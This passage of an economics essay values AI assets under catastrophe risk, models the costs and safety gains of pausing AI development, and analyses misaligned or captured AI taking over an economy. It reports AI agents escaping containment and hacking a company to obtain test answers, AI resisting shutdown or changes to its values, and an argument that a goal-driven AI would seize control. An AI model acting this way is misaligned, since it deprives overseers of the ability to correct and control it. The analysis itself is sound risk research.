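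A risk-neutral owner multiplies the hazard in the formula by the share lost, so a 1.7 percent chance of losing 29 percent is equivalent to about a 0.5 percent chance of losing everything. This risk reduces the asset's value from 33 times income to about 29 times income. A 1.7 percent chance of losing everything would reduce it to 21 times income.

The loss matters more if the owner also becomes poorer at the same time. If the owner's consumption falls by 29 percent in the same disaster, an extra dollar is worth 1/0.71^γ times as much to them as before, where γ is risk aversion. This is about twice as much at γ = 2 and nearly four times as much at γ = 4. With the interest rate held at 8 percent, the asset's value at γ = 4 falls to about 20, the same as with a 2 percent hazard of total loss that is unrelated to the owner's consumption.

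Because of this weighting, a few deep losses matter more than many shallow ones. Barro wanted to explain why shares have earned about 7 percentage points a year more than government bills. At γ = 4, if every disaster caused a 25 percent loss, the probability of disaster would have to be nearly 14 percent a year to explain the gap. If every disaster caused a 50 percent loss, 1 percent a year would be enough.

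Barro also found that a danger to the whole economy can raise share prices. At γ = 4, adding the 1.7 percent risk of disaster roughly doubled the price of shares in the model, from 9.7 times earnings to 19.6. People facing a dangerous future want to save more, which lowers the return they require from shares from 12.8 percent to 7.1, while expected growth falls only from 2.5 percent to 2. In the formula, r falls by more than the hazard adds. Disaster risk raises share prices in this way only when γ is above 1. If the risk is confined to one country that trades in world markets, it lowers the price of that country's shares at any γ, since investors can put their savings elsewhere. So a high price for AI shares would not show that investors think the economy is safe. People in Barro's model are worse off for facing the danger, even though their shares cost more.

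Two assumptions limit how far these results carry over to AI. First, Barro's shareholders always keep their property, which leaves out capture. Barro mentions that during the German inflation of the early 1920s, the market value of the carmaker Daimler fell to the price of 327 of its cars. One explanation is that investors expected a communist government to take the company.

The other assumption is that growth resumes from the lower level and the lost output never comes back. *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursúa, 2012) describes later models that allow for recoveries, which can greatly change the valuation. If income drops by 29 percent but the shortfall then shrinks by 20 percent a year, the asset growing at 5 percent loses about 4 percent of its value instead of 29.

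### A hazard that nobody knows

Nobody can measure the hazard of an advanced AI system the way Barro counted depressions. Suppose an owner thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent a year. The average is 5.5 percent, but using it in the formula gives the wrong answer. Over fifty years, the chance of survival is 61 percent in the first case and less than 1 percent in the second. The average chance is 31 percent, the same as under a constant hazard of about 2.4 percent a year.

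The average hazard falls because dangerous assets tend to fail early, so an asset that has lasted twenty years is probably one of the safer ones.

| Years survived | Odds that the hazard is 1 percent | Hazard in the next year | Average effective hazard so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 5.5 percent | – |
| 10 | 71 percent | 3.6 percent | 4.5 percent |
| 20 | 86 percent | 2.3 percent | 3.7 percent |
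| 50 | 99 percent | 1.1 percent | 2.4 percent |

With a discount rate r of 8 percent and a growth rate g of 5 percent, the asset is worth 25 times income if the hazard is 1 percent and 7.7 times if it is 10 percent. If the two hazards are equally likely, the right value today is the average of those values, about 16 times income. Using the average hazard of 5.5 percent instead gives less than 12. A long-lived asset is therefore worth more when the hazard is uncertain than when it is known to equal the same average, because the asset lasts longest in the case where it is also worth most.

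In Cropper's resource model, the society has no reason to change its plan each time the resource survives another year, because the original plan already allowed for what survival would reveal.

This way of learning works only if the hazard stays the same while the record builds up. A decade without a disaster at one level of AI capability is weak evidence that a much more capable system is safe, because that system may be dangerous in new ways.

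### Hazards that depend on size or speed

If the hazard depends on the state of the asset, it matters whether danger comes from having the technology or from advancing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, separate state risk, which accrues with the time spent at a technology level, from transition risk, which accrues with each advance to a new level. Nuclear arsenals create state risk every year that they exist. An experiment that might cause a catastrophe the first time someone tries it creates transition risk. Cropper's models include early examples of both: in one, the stock of pollution sets the chance of disaster at each moment, and in the other, each extra ton mined might exhaust the resource.

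*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes state hazard in AI as the danger that a deployed model will act against its developers' intentions. This danger grows with each month the model is in use. Step hazard, Gan's term for transition risk, comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.

The split between state risk and transition risk determines how the chance of catastrophe changes when development speeds up or slows down. Gan starts from a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI during a full-speed takeoff, an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period, of about 1.39. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats half of the hazard as state risk in its baseline. With that split, and with no change in safety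 methods, halving the speed of development would double the state risk and raise the chance of catastrophe to 88 percent. Doubling the speed would lower it to 65 percent. If all the risk were transition risk, the chance would be 75 percent at any speed. Holding safety methods fixed is a strong assumption, because the main argument for slowing down is that extra time would produce better ones.

An owner's valuation also changes if transition risk rises with growth. Suppose each percentage point of growth adds 0.4 points of risk. At 5 percent growth the risk is 2 percent, and the asset is worth 20 times income, as before. At 7 percent growth the risk is 2.8 percent, and the asset is worth 26 times income, compared with 33 times if the risk had stayed at 2 percent. If each point of growth added more than one point of risk, faster growth would make the asset worth less.

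With state risk, an asset's value depends on how the hazard changes over time. Take an asset growing at 5 percent a year with a hazard of 1 percent today. If the hazard stays constant, the asset is worth 25 times income. If the hazard rises by 5 percent a year, in step with the asset's size, the multiple is about 18. If it falls by 5 percent a year as the owner learns to run the system safely, the multiple is about 29. The risk today is the same in all three cases, so an investor can't tell from a report on current safety which value is right.

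Even if the chance of an interruption stays constant, the loss from one may grow as people come to depend on the asset. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) models a programme that cools the planet by reflecting sunlight while carbon keeps building up in the air. If the programme stopped, the warming it had masked would arrive within a few years. The model sets the chance of a stop at 0.5 percent a year, rules out a restart, and lets the permanent damage to productivity grow to 12.5 percent as carbon accumulates. Shares in fossil-fuel companies first gain from the programme because it lowers carbon taxes, but at high carbon levels the risk of a stop makes them very risky to own. Because a stop would make people poorer, investors price it as if it were more likely than it is. The programme still raises welfare under the main assumptions, and fails to do so only if stops are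 very likely and already damaging at moderate carbon levels. Similarly, if an economy handed most of its work to AI, the loss from a sudden stop could grow each year as people forgot how to do that work.

### When the formula gives no finite value

If g is greater than r + h, the formula does not apply, because the sum grows without limit. Suppose a company's AI system earned income that grew 15 percent a year, with an interest rate of 8 percent and a hazard of 2 percent. Each year's expected income would be worth about 5 percent more today than the previous year's. The first fifty years of income would be worth 224 times current annual income, and the first hundred about 2,900 times. The total would be finite only if the hazard were above 7 percent a year.

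No asset can grow faster than the economy for ever. If the company's income began at a thousandth of national income, and national income grew at 2 percent, the company would earn more than the whole country after 53 years. The rest of the economy may speed up too, which raises interest rates, as in the economy of self-copying machines, or growth may slow as land or energy runs short. A finite value therefore requires an assumption about how long the boom lasts. With 15 percent growth for twenty years and 2 percent afterwards, the asset is worth 68 times income. A thirty-year boom makes it worth 126 times income, and a forty-year boom 220 times. Without the hazard, the twenty-year boom would give 111 times income, so the hazard removes 39 percent of the value, but the investor's guess about the length of the boom matters even more.

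A society adding up utility over time faces a similar problem, with a different solution. If extinction counts as zero, the rate of impatience is ρ and consumption grows at g, total utility is finite when ρ + h is greater than (1 − γ)g. At γ = 0.5, with ρ and h both at 1 percent, growth above 4 percent makes future welfare infinite, and any project that might start such growth would seem worth almost any sacrifice. At γ = 1 or more, every constant growth rate gives a finite total. Above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even a singularity gives a finite total.

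Disaster risk can also make an asset's value infinite. In Barro's model, a 1.7 percent yearly chance of a disaster that halves consumption is enough once γ reaches about 3.7, because people that averse to being poor in the future would pay any price for an asset that still pays out in bad times. Barro notes that assuming people are more impatient always makes the value finite again. No market could pay an infinite price, so such a result is a reason to change the assumptions.

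### Several dangers at once

When an asset faces several independent hazards of total loss, the hazard rates add up, but removing all the hazards is worth more than the sum of the gains from removing each one alone. Suppose an asset with r at 8 percent and g at 5 faces two hazards of 2 percent each, which makes it worth 14.3 times income. Removing one hazard adds 5.7 to that multiple, and removing the second adds another 13.3, because an asset that is safe from one danger is more worth protecting from the other. If each fix costs 30 percent of remaining future income, one fix alone lowers the multiple slightly, to 14.0, while both together raise it to 16.3. An owner who assessed the two fixes separately would reject both and miss this gain.

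For society, the error can go the other way. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) considers two catastrophes that will each halve future consumption unless people prevent them. With γ = 2 and no discounting, people would give up 40 percent of their present and future consumption to prevent either one, but only 60 percent to prevent both. If preventing each costs 35 percent, either project looks worthwhile on its own, yet the best choice is to prevent only one. Paying for the first leaves people so much poorer that the second payment would hurt them more than the second catastrophe. Leaving one catastrophe unprevented also makes the other worse, because it will hit a poorer society. If only one catastrophe threatened, people would give up just 33 percent to prevent it.

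The two examples differ because the owner was risk-neutral and stood to lose everything, while Martin and Pindyck's society has γ above 1 and loses part of its consumption in each catastrophe. When γ = 1 in their model, a government can judge each project by its own costs and benefits.

Above 1, even dealing with the worst danger first can be a mistake. In an example with three catastrophes, preventing the first costs a third of consumption and is worth a half. Preventing each of the other two costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first, and preventing all three would be better still. But the best plan is to prevent the two smaller ones and accept the risk of the largest. By this reasoning, a government deciding how much to spend on making AI safe would also have to know what it plans to spend on pandemics and nuclear war.

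## Halts: what stopping an AI system costs and what it buys

In the formula D/(r + h − g), every stop is bad luck, like a forest fire. Some stops would be, since saboteurs may wreck a data centre, a supplier may cut off chips or power, or the system may fail. But a developer, a legislature or a group of governments can also stop an AI system on purpose, at a time they choose, usually to gain time to make it safer. Both kinds of stop reduce output, but a breakdown has no benefit to offset the loss.

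A shareholder has little reason to care whether a law or a fire closes an AI company, since both are equally outside the shareholder's control and both add to the hazard rate. But the people who decide on a halt need to know whether the extra time is worth the lost output.

### Proposals to stop or slow AI

On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to halt some AI development. It has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, combines a permanent ban on superintelligent AI with a temporary pause on advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new federal agency was running and had set safety rules. The agency would check AI systems for dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators would face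 up to 20 years in prison. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment.

The cost of such a law depends on its definitions. Under the summary's definition, an AI system is superintelligent if it matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Most systems able to replace human labour would probably qualify, so the ban would remove the compounding asset altogether. The pause has no fixed length. At the earlier example's 8 percent discount rate, a two-year pause would cost the owner about 15 percent of the asset's value, and a ten-year pause about 55 percent.

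Sanders had already introduced a bill in March, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would stop construction until Congress passed safeguards on AI. Existing models could keep running, but the supply of computing power would grow more slowly, and the cost of a pause depends heavily on that growth.

There are milder options between a ban and full speed. The AI Futures Project published four of them in *How to Pace the US Frontier* (August 2026), and Gan describes them:

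- a temporary pause on improving the strongest models, with all computing power going to customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent
- a lag on the models that a company may use for its own AI research, for example nine months
- a cap on existential risk, for example 1 percent per company per month, with outside assessors as judges

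Developers can also halt on their own. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to promise this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 dropped this unilateral promise in February 2026. The policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July, is voluntary (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

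### What a halt would cost a company

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, which required it to describe its risks to investors in a registration statement called an S-1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow down any further unless the whole industry does. By his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. A company that believes this would expect to lose a great deal by pausing alone.

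Anthropic also warned in the filing that a serious incident at any AI company could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A halt imposed by regulators would affect every AI company at once, so an investor who spread money across several of them would still lose.

A deliberate halt might also fail. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that AI models could "resist shutdown". Anthropic also warned that AI that helps build its successors may pass on flaws that are difficult to detect. An inherited flaw could cause an unplanned halt, and if every version had it, the owner would have no sound version to switch to.

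A company that has already ordered its computers must keep paying for them during a halt. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, and its money on hand at $131 billion. If a halt stopped all sales, that money would cover the payments for less than two years.

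Pausing only the development of new models would cost the company much less at first. It could keep selling access to its existing models, and could sell more of it because computing power would move from research to serving customers. Its losses would come later, if a competitor that had kept developing new models released a better one.

Directors might still choose a pause that shareholders dislike. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That lets the board accept a costly halt but doesn't require it to order one.

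### How delay can buy safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that slowing down could allow another year or two for safety work. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the value of that time.

The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. A leading AI company divides its computing power among customers (45 percent), research on stronger AI models (50 percent) and safety research (5 percent). Its total computing power doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, and the final AI model does research ten times as fast as the initial one on the same computers. Research is therefore about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start.

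Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that protects every later model:

hazard = hazard without safety knowledge × e^(−S).

When safety research gets its usual 5 percent of the company's computing power, a month of it reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent, so halving the hazard takes about eight months. Extra computing power speeds up the research, but with diminishing returns. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, it would learn 2.7 times as fast and halve the hazard in 2.9 months.

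Suppose a regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed about 4.9 percent a month for three leading companies together, and that no advance in capability will come more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard rate can exceed 1, and this one would leave a 6 percent chance of surviving the month.) That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the hazard 5.8 times, which takes at least 17.2 months even if the company does nothing else. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay. The regulator therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the model assumes.

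The company must also develop its models during those 30 months. Gan's solution is to learn first and then replay. For up to a year, the company stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the development path it would have followed at full speed, a year late. This second phase is cheap because computing power has grown in the meantime. If K is total computing power, G its growth rate, x₀ the original research share, τ the delay and u the time since development began, then

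x₀·e^(−Gτ) · K(τ + u) = x₀ · K(u).

Gan calls this the replay identity. The right side is the research computing power of a company that never paused, and the left side is that of a company that starts τ months late and uses a smaller share of its computing power for research. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late needs one eighth of its total to do the research that would have taken one half without the delay. It can use the other seven eighths for safety research or customers.

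The identity depends on computing power growing during the pause. If it doubled only once a year, the late company would need a quarter of it. If it didn't grow, the company would again need half and would have little to spare. A moratorium on data centres, combined with a pause on models, could remove much of what makes the pause affordable.

| Policy | Lowest safety productivity that keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity | Five-year value of services lost | Two-year value of services lost |
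|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 3.06 | 75 percent | 0 | 0 |
| Learn for a year, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 2 percent | 13 percent | 100 percent |
| Learn for a year, then return to the usual 5 percent for safety | 1.08 | 9 percent | 4.7 percent | 51 percent |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40 percent into safety | 1.00 | 8 percent | 4.1 percent | 52 percent |

The table gives the productivity of safety research relative to the assumed value of 1. The most cautious policy still leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if productivity is 0.69, the lowest value at which the policy works. A regulator who can rule out productivity below 1 can choose the policy that loses the fewest services, 4.1 percent of the five-year total. Evidence about how well safety research works would therefore be worth about 9 percent of five-year services.

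The losses over five years look small because computing power keeps growing and full service returns after the takeoff, but a company might not last that long. Under the most cautious policy, customers get no service for 30 months, and Anthropic's cash on hand would cover its computing bills for less than 24 months. A company with such commitments is unlikely to adopt this policy without help from a government or its suppliers.

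### How far to trust the numbers

The 75 percent risk, the 18 months, the year of permissible delay and the number of companies are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not estimates from data. The productivity of safety research is derived from another of its judgments, that strict outside risk assessment would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats such assessment as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to reduce the risk that much. The division of computing power and the tenfold research gain are illustrative.

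Others put the danger much lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, and a forecasting group, Samotsvety, that gave 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Gan doesn't convert risk into services, but a rough comparison is possible if we assume that a catastrophe ends all services and that a lower starting risk reduces every hazard in proportion. The short pause then increases expected services if the risk at full speed is above about 4.5 percent, and the long pause does so if it is above about 14 percent. At the surveys' figures, customers would gain from the short pause even if they cared only about service, but the long pause would be worthwhile only if human lives were also given some value.

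The monthly ceiling gives much less protection than it seems to. A hazard of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The policies in the table do better because their hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end. A cap on the total hazard would directly limit the overall chance of catastrophe.

The results also assume that safety methods developed on today's models still work on much stronger ones. If half of what was learned from today's models became useless as capability rose, a company that learned first would need its safety research to be more productive than the forecasters' judgments imply.

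### When to pause, and when pausing backfires

During a pause, people remain exposed to the current model while researchers learn how to protect them from later ones. Gan measures the value of a one-month pause as

m·A − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of the takeoff, with 5 percent of computing power on safety, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The same month becomes worthless by month 16. The model in use is by then dangerous, and little of the journey remains to protect.

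Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a case for pausing later, because stronger models can make safety research more productive. Gan tests this by letting the productivity of safety research triple over the takeoff. That alone doesn't change the best time to start, which is immediately. If half of the early knowledge also becomes obsolete, the best start for a year-long pause moves to month 9, and the chance of catastrophe is 27 percent instead of 30. This is a modest gain from waiting, and a regulator who waits has to be sure of acting before the dangerous last few months.

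A slowdown can also do harm, because it adds state risk. If safety research achieves nothing, holding development to 7.7 percent of computing power stretches the takeoff to 30 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers use older models raises it by 16.8 percentage points, since most of the delay then comes at the end of the takeoff.

A year-long pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, even if nobody learns anything during it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later moves through the dangerous levels faster. But this result assumes that doubling the speed of an advance only doubles its monthly danger. If a rushed advance is more dangerous than that, the computing power built up during the pause becomes a threat. The AI Futures Project warns of a similar danger with treaties, because computing power that countries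 leave unused under a treaty could produce a very fast takeoff when it ends.

### Waiting as an option

Gan's regulator has to commit to a rule before learning how well safety research works. A society can often do better by waiting for information before deciding. Waiting has a value of its own when the harm is irreversible, so Freeman and Groom recommend real options methods for such cases.

Suppose an AI system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, in which case deploying it is worth 100. Otherwise it causes permanent damage of 300. Deploying now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average, so a government that had to choose between now and never should go ahead. If five years of testing would reveal whether the system is safe, the government could wait and deploy it only if it is. At a 3 percent discount rate, that plan is worth 69 today, 49 more than deploying at once.

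Testing would only need to catch about one in twenty dangerous cases for waiting to match deploying now. If it caught half, waiting would be worth 43. If it caught none, the five-year wait would lose 3 and bring no benefit.

If the government can withdraw a dangerous system quickly, so that the damage is 15 instead of 300, deploying now is worth 77 and becomes better than waiting, which is worth 69. The argument for a pause therefore depends on whether the harm would be permanent, and it is weakest for ordinary failures that an owner can notice and repair.

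The value of a halt also depends on how people learn about a system's dangers. Some dangers show up in laboratory tests, and a halt gives researchers time to find them. Others appear only when many people use a system, so a full halt would keep people from learning about them. A small, reversible release could teach more. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) and Gans (2025) study how to adopt a technology while society learns about its harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), according to Gan, show that a speed limit that adapts over time gives the best worst-case guarantee when a regulator doesn't know how that learning will happen. Such a limit has an advantage over both a ban and an unlimited release because it lets people gain some experience before they take irreversible steps.

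### People who die while they wait

The example leaves out a harm of waiting. If transformative AI would bring much better medicine, some people will die during a delay who would otherwise have lived. This matters most to people alive now, the group named in Bostrom's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*.

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 percent of everyone alive. A generous assumption is that a successful AI would have saved all of them. Someone who dies during a year's delay loses the same future as someone who dies in an AI catastrophe, however long that future would have been. So for the average person alive today, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If AI would have saved only half of those who die, the threshold falls to about 0.35 points.

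An early pause easily passes this test under the AI Futures Project's judgments. Its first month lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 2.9 percentage points, while about 0.06 percent of people die in that month. If the risk at full speed were only 5 percent, the first month would still lower it by about 0.4 points, and that gain would outweigh the deaths unless safety research were less than a sixth as productive as assumed. Late in the takeoff, another month of delay increases the risk of catastrophe, and people still die in the meantime.

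Old and young people have conflicting interests in a pause, which is lost in averages. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying within a year, or 0.4 percent a month, and would gain from a pause only if the risk of catastrophe at full speed is above 5 percent. A 20-year-old, whose yearly risk of death is nearer 0.1 percent, would gain from almost any pause that reduced the risk of catastrophe. Anyone who also counts future generations has a stronger reason to wait, since humanity can recover from deaths during a delay but not from extinction.

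### An economy that cannot do without its machines

*The Economics of p(doom)* explains why people would keep handing work to AI even if they were worried, which would make a halt more expensive. Firms that keep slow human decision-makers lose business to firms that don't, and human decisions would hold back growth across the whole economy. Growiec and Prettner also expect the transfer of control to be irreversible, because AI would keep improving faster than people. If people no longer knew how to run the economy, they would depend on a system they could not repair if it failed.

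AI's share of income would be a poor guide to the loss. Take the earlier example in which machines do half of the tasks and tasks replace each other poorly (an elasticity of 0.5). Before AI, one unit of workers doing every task produces 1. With ten units of machines, output is 3.6. Machines are so plentiful that they earn only 9 percent of income. If they stop and workers take back all their old tasks, output returns to 1, a fall of 73 percent. The fall is larger if workers have lost their skills:

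| Workers' skill at the tasks machines had taken over | Output after a halt | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| As good as before | 1.0 | 73 percent |
| Half as good | 0.69 | 81 percent |
| A tenth as good | 0.23 | 94 percent |
| None | 0 | 100 percent |

These figures apply only once workers have had time to move between jobs. In the first days of a sudden halt, few would have moved, and output could fall close to zero even if workers had kept all their skills. A one-day outage might do little damage, but one lasting several months could stop the supply of food.

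When the machines halt, their owner loses 9 percent of national income, and everyone else bears the rest of the loss. The owner will therefore spend less than is best for society on backup systems and protection from sabotage. Markets don't correct this, because the price of the machines' work reflects the low cost of one more unit, not how much people would lose if they had none.

Keeping some people in practice would be insurance against a halt. If the machines had a 1 percent chance each year of stopping for a year, and training kept workers as good as before instead of a tenth as good, the training would save 0.2 percent of output a year on average. But the savings would come when people were desperately poor, so a society with risk aversion of 2 would give up as much as 11 percent of its output every year for the training.

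Dependence also makes it harder to stop an AI system on purpose. Early on, a government can order a halt and lose a few percent of output. Once a halt would cost three quarters of output, the government's threat to order one is hardly credible, even if it has good evidence that the system is dangerous.

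## Misaligned or captured AI: growth that goes to someone else

A misaligned or captured AI system keeps running, and output may go on growing, while the people who used to benefit receive less of it or nothing. This is harder to notice than a halt, which makes output fall. Gross domestic product (GDP) gives poor warning because it adds up what an economy produces regardless of who uses it.

In the economy of self-copying machines described earlier, people saved 20 percent of output and consumed the rest, and growth approached 15 percent a year. Suppose an AI takes over that economy and leaves people nothing to consume. If it spends the 80 percent they used to consume on things that are useless to people, growth is still 15 percent. If it spends that 80 percent on more machines, growth rises to 95 percent.

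### Hardware and software

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner use a model that sorts inputs by what they do. Hardware is whatever performs a physical action, such as a machine, a robot, a computer or a human body. Software is whatever supplies the instructions, which can be human thought or a computer program. Output requires both:

Y = F(X, S)

where X is hardware and S is software. Neither can replace the other, since a factory is useless without instructions. But people and AI can replace each other within software, once AI can do every mental task. Leaving out manual labour, the model becomes

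Y = F(αK, A(hN + ψχK)).

Here K is the stock of machines and α is how much physical work each unit does. N is the number of people and h is their skill. The product χK is computing hardware, ψ is the quality of the algorithms that run on it, and A is the state of technology, which makes all instructions more productive.

Investment can increase K but not N. As machines multiply, the human term hN becomes negligible, and both inputs to F grow with K. Output is then proportional to the stock of computers and robots. Growiec and Prettner expect output to grow 20 to 30 percent a year, about as fast as computing hardware has in the past.

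A simple version of the model shows what happens to incomes. Hardware and software have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and people supply one unit of thinking. Under full automation, each unit of machines can also do one unit of thinking.

| Machines | Output if only people can think | People's share of income | Output under full automation | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
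| 1 | 1.0 | 50 percent | 1.3 | 17 percent |
| 10 | 1.8 | 91 percent | 10.5 | 4 percent |
| 100 | 2.0 | 99 percent | 100.5 | 0.5 percent |

Income goes to whichever input is scarce. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Growiec (2026) traces this pattern from manual labour before industry to machines and then to skilled work, and expects AI software to be next. He expects the last shift to be to computers and robots, because better technology multiplies software but not hardware. In the example with ten machines, software earns 48 percent of income under full automation. If better technology makes all instructions ten times as productive, software's share falls to 8 percent and the owners of the hardware receive the other 92 percent.

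### Must people give up control?

Growiec and Prettner also claim that full automation requires an AI takeover, by which they mean that AI makes the key decisions and people can no longer interfere. They argue that production depends on tasks such as managing firms, governing and commanding armies. Output can't explode while people keep these tasks, and the competition described earlier pushes firms and countries to hand them to AI. They also argue that an AI with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and acquire resources, so it may take control even if no one offers it.

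Keeping people in charge of some decisions would eventually limit growth, but the limit might not matter for a long time. In the earlier model where tasks are poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of 0.5), suppose people keep 1 percent of the tasks and everyone works on those. Output could then rise to 10,000 times its level before AI, which would take about 46 years at 20 percent growth. If machines can't make up for scarce human decisions at all, the ceiling is 100 times, which would take 23 years at that rate. If oversight takes 10 percent of the tasks, the two ceilings fall to 100 and 10 times. Growth would slow before it reached any of these ceilings, but a large boom is still possible while people keep some of the decisions.

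Growiec and Prettner expect transformative AI to speed up growth even if people stay in control, though without an explosion. But when they compare welfare, they set growth without a takeover at 1.75 percent, the historical rate. This leaves out faster growth under human control, so people seem to give up more growth by staying in control than the paper's own argument implies.

Their definition of takeover also combines making decisions with having the final say, though different parties can hold these roles. Shareholders let managers run a company and can still dismiss them. People might let AI make every routine decision while keeping the power to set its goals, inspect its work and replace it. Using that power would take few human hours. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) analyses such an economy, in which AI performs every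 essential task, but people still own the machines and governments still tax them.

It is harder to say whether people could exercise such control in practice. Unlike shareholders replacing a manager, people who distrust an AI may have only copies of it to choose from. They would also need to understand its work well enough to know when to step in. So the economic argument establishes a strong incentive to hand over control, which is less than Growiec and Prettner claim but still worrying.

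### Four ways to fail after a takeover

If people do lose control, their welfare depends on what the AI maximises. In the best case, it chooses human consumption C over time to maximise

∫ e^(−ρt) u(C(t)) dt,

where ρ is the rate of impatience and u is utility. Each year's output goes either to consumption or to new machines. The survival probability M(t) stays at 1, if AI is the only danger. Growiec and Prettner then change the objective, or leave out a danger, in four ways.

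| Failure | What the AI maximises | Survival probability M(t) | When the loss comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ignores people | Utility from some other good, C† | 0 from the start | At the takeover |
| Its proxy for welfare is too narrow | Utility from C₁, only part of what people need | 1, then 0 | When it can produce C₁ without the rest |
| Its proxy is too wide | Utility from C and a lethal good, C† | 1, then 0 | When the lethal good reaches people |
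| Side effects mount | Utility from C, underestimating a growing danger | Falls gradually towards 0 | At random, with rising probability |

The standard example of an AI that ignores people is one that makes paperclips. Even without hostility, it uses energy and materials that people need to live, because its objective places no value on human consumption, which takes resources away from making paperclips.

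A narrow proxy works the same way on a smaller scale. Suppose people need C₁ + C₂, where C₂ might be fresh water or breathable air, and the AI counts only C₁. The AI cuts C₂ to the minimum because producing it uses resources that could have gone to C₁. As long as the AI can't supply C₁ without C₂, people may live extremely well. They would then learn nothing about the danger from years of safety and rising consumption, so the earlier method of learning an asset's hazard from its record would fail.

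If the proxy is too wide, the AI treats something deadly as a benefit. Growiec and Prettner give the examples of a bacterium that is useful for producing energy but kills people, and a new drug that induces bliss. Here too, the loss can come immediately or after a long period of growth.

Side effects do their damage gradually. In one version of the model, the yearly hazard of extinction is ε·log(C), where ε measures how dangerous consumption is. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate g, then

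M(t) = e^(−εgt²/2)

and humanity's expected remaining lifespan is √(π/(2εg)). Take ε = 0.001 and growth of 30 percent a year. The hazard is 0.3 percent after ten years and 3 percent after a hundred. Survival is 69 percent likely for fifty years and 22 percent likely for a hundred, and the expected lifespan is 72 years. With growth of 7.5 percent, the expected lifespan is 145 years, so growing four times as fast halves it. Whether the extra consumption is worth the lost years depends on how quickly utility levels off, the question a planner weighing growth against extinction has to answer.

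The formula is a guess about how danger grows, and the dangers behind it range from pollution to engineered weapons and the loss of human purpose. Growiec and Prettner also write the survival probability into this AI's objective, which doesn't fit the failure they describe. An AI that estimated the hazard correctly would slow consumption or spend on safety. The failure needs an AI that misjudges the danger and later resists correction. Resistance is plausible, since an AI that let people change its goals would be less likely to achieve its present ones. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who saw Anthropic's Claude resist a change to its values. (Their fifth failure, an AI that stops working, is a halt.)

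Even an AI devoted to human welfare would have to decide how to weigh one person's against another's. If it maximised total utility, it might prefer an enormous population with lives barely worth living. If it maximised average utility, it would have reason to keep the population small. If it cared only about the worst-off person, it would redistribute until everyone had the same. People disagree about these aims, so many could end up in a future they would have rejected.

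### Two economies on one planet

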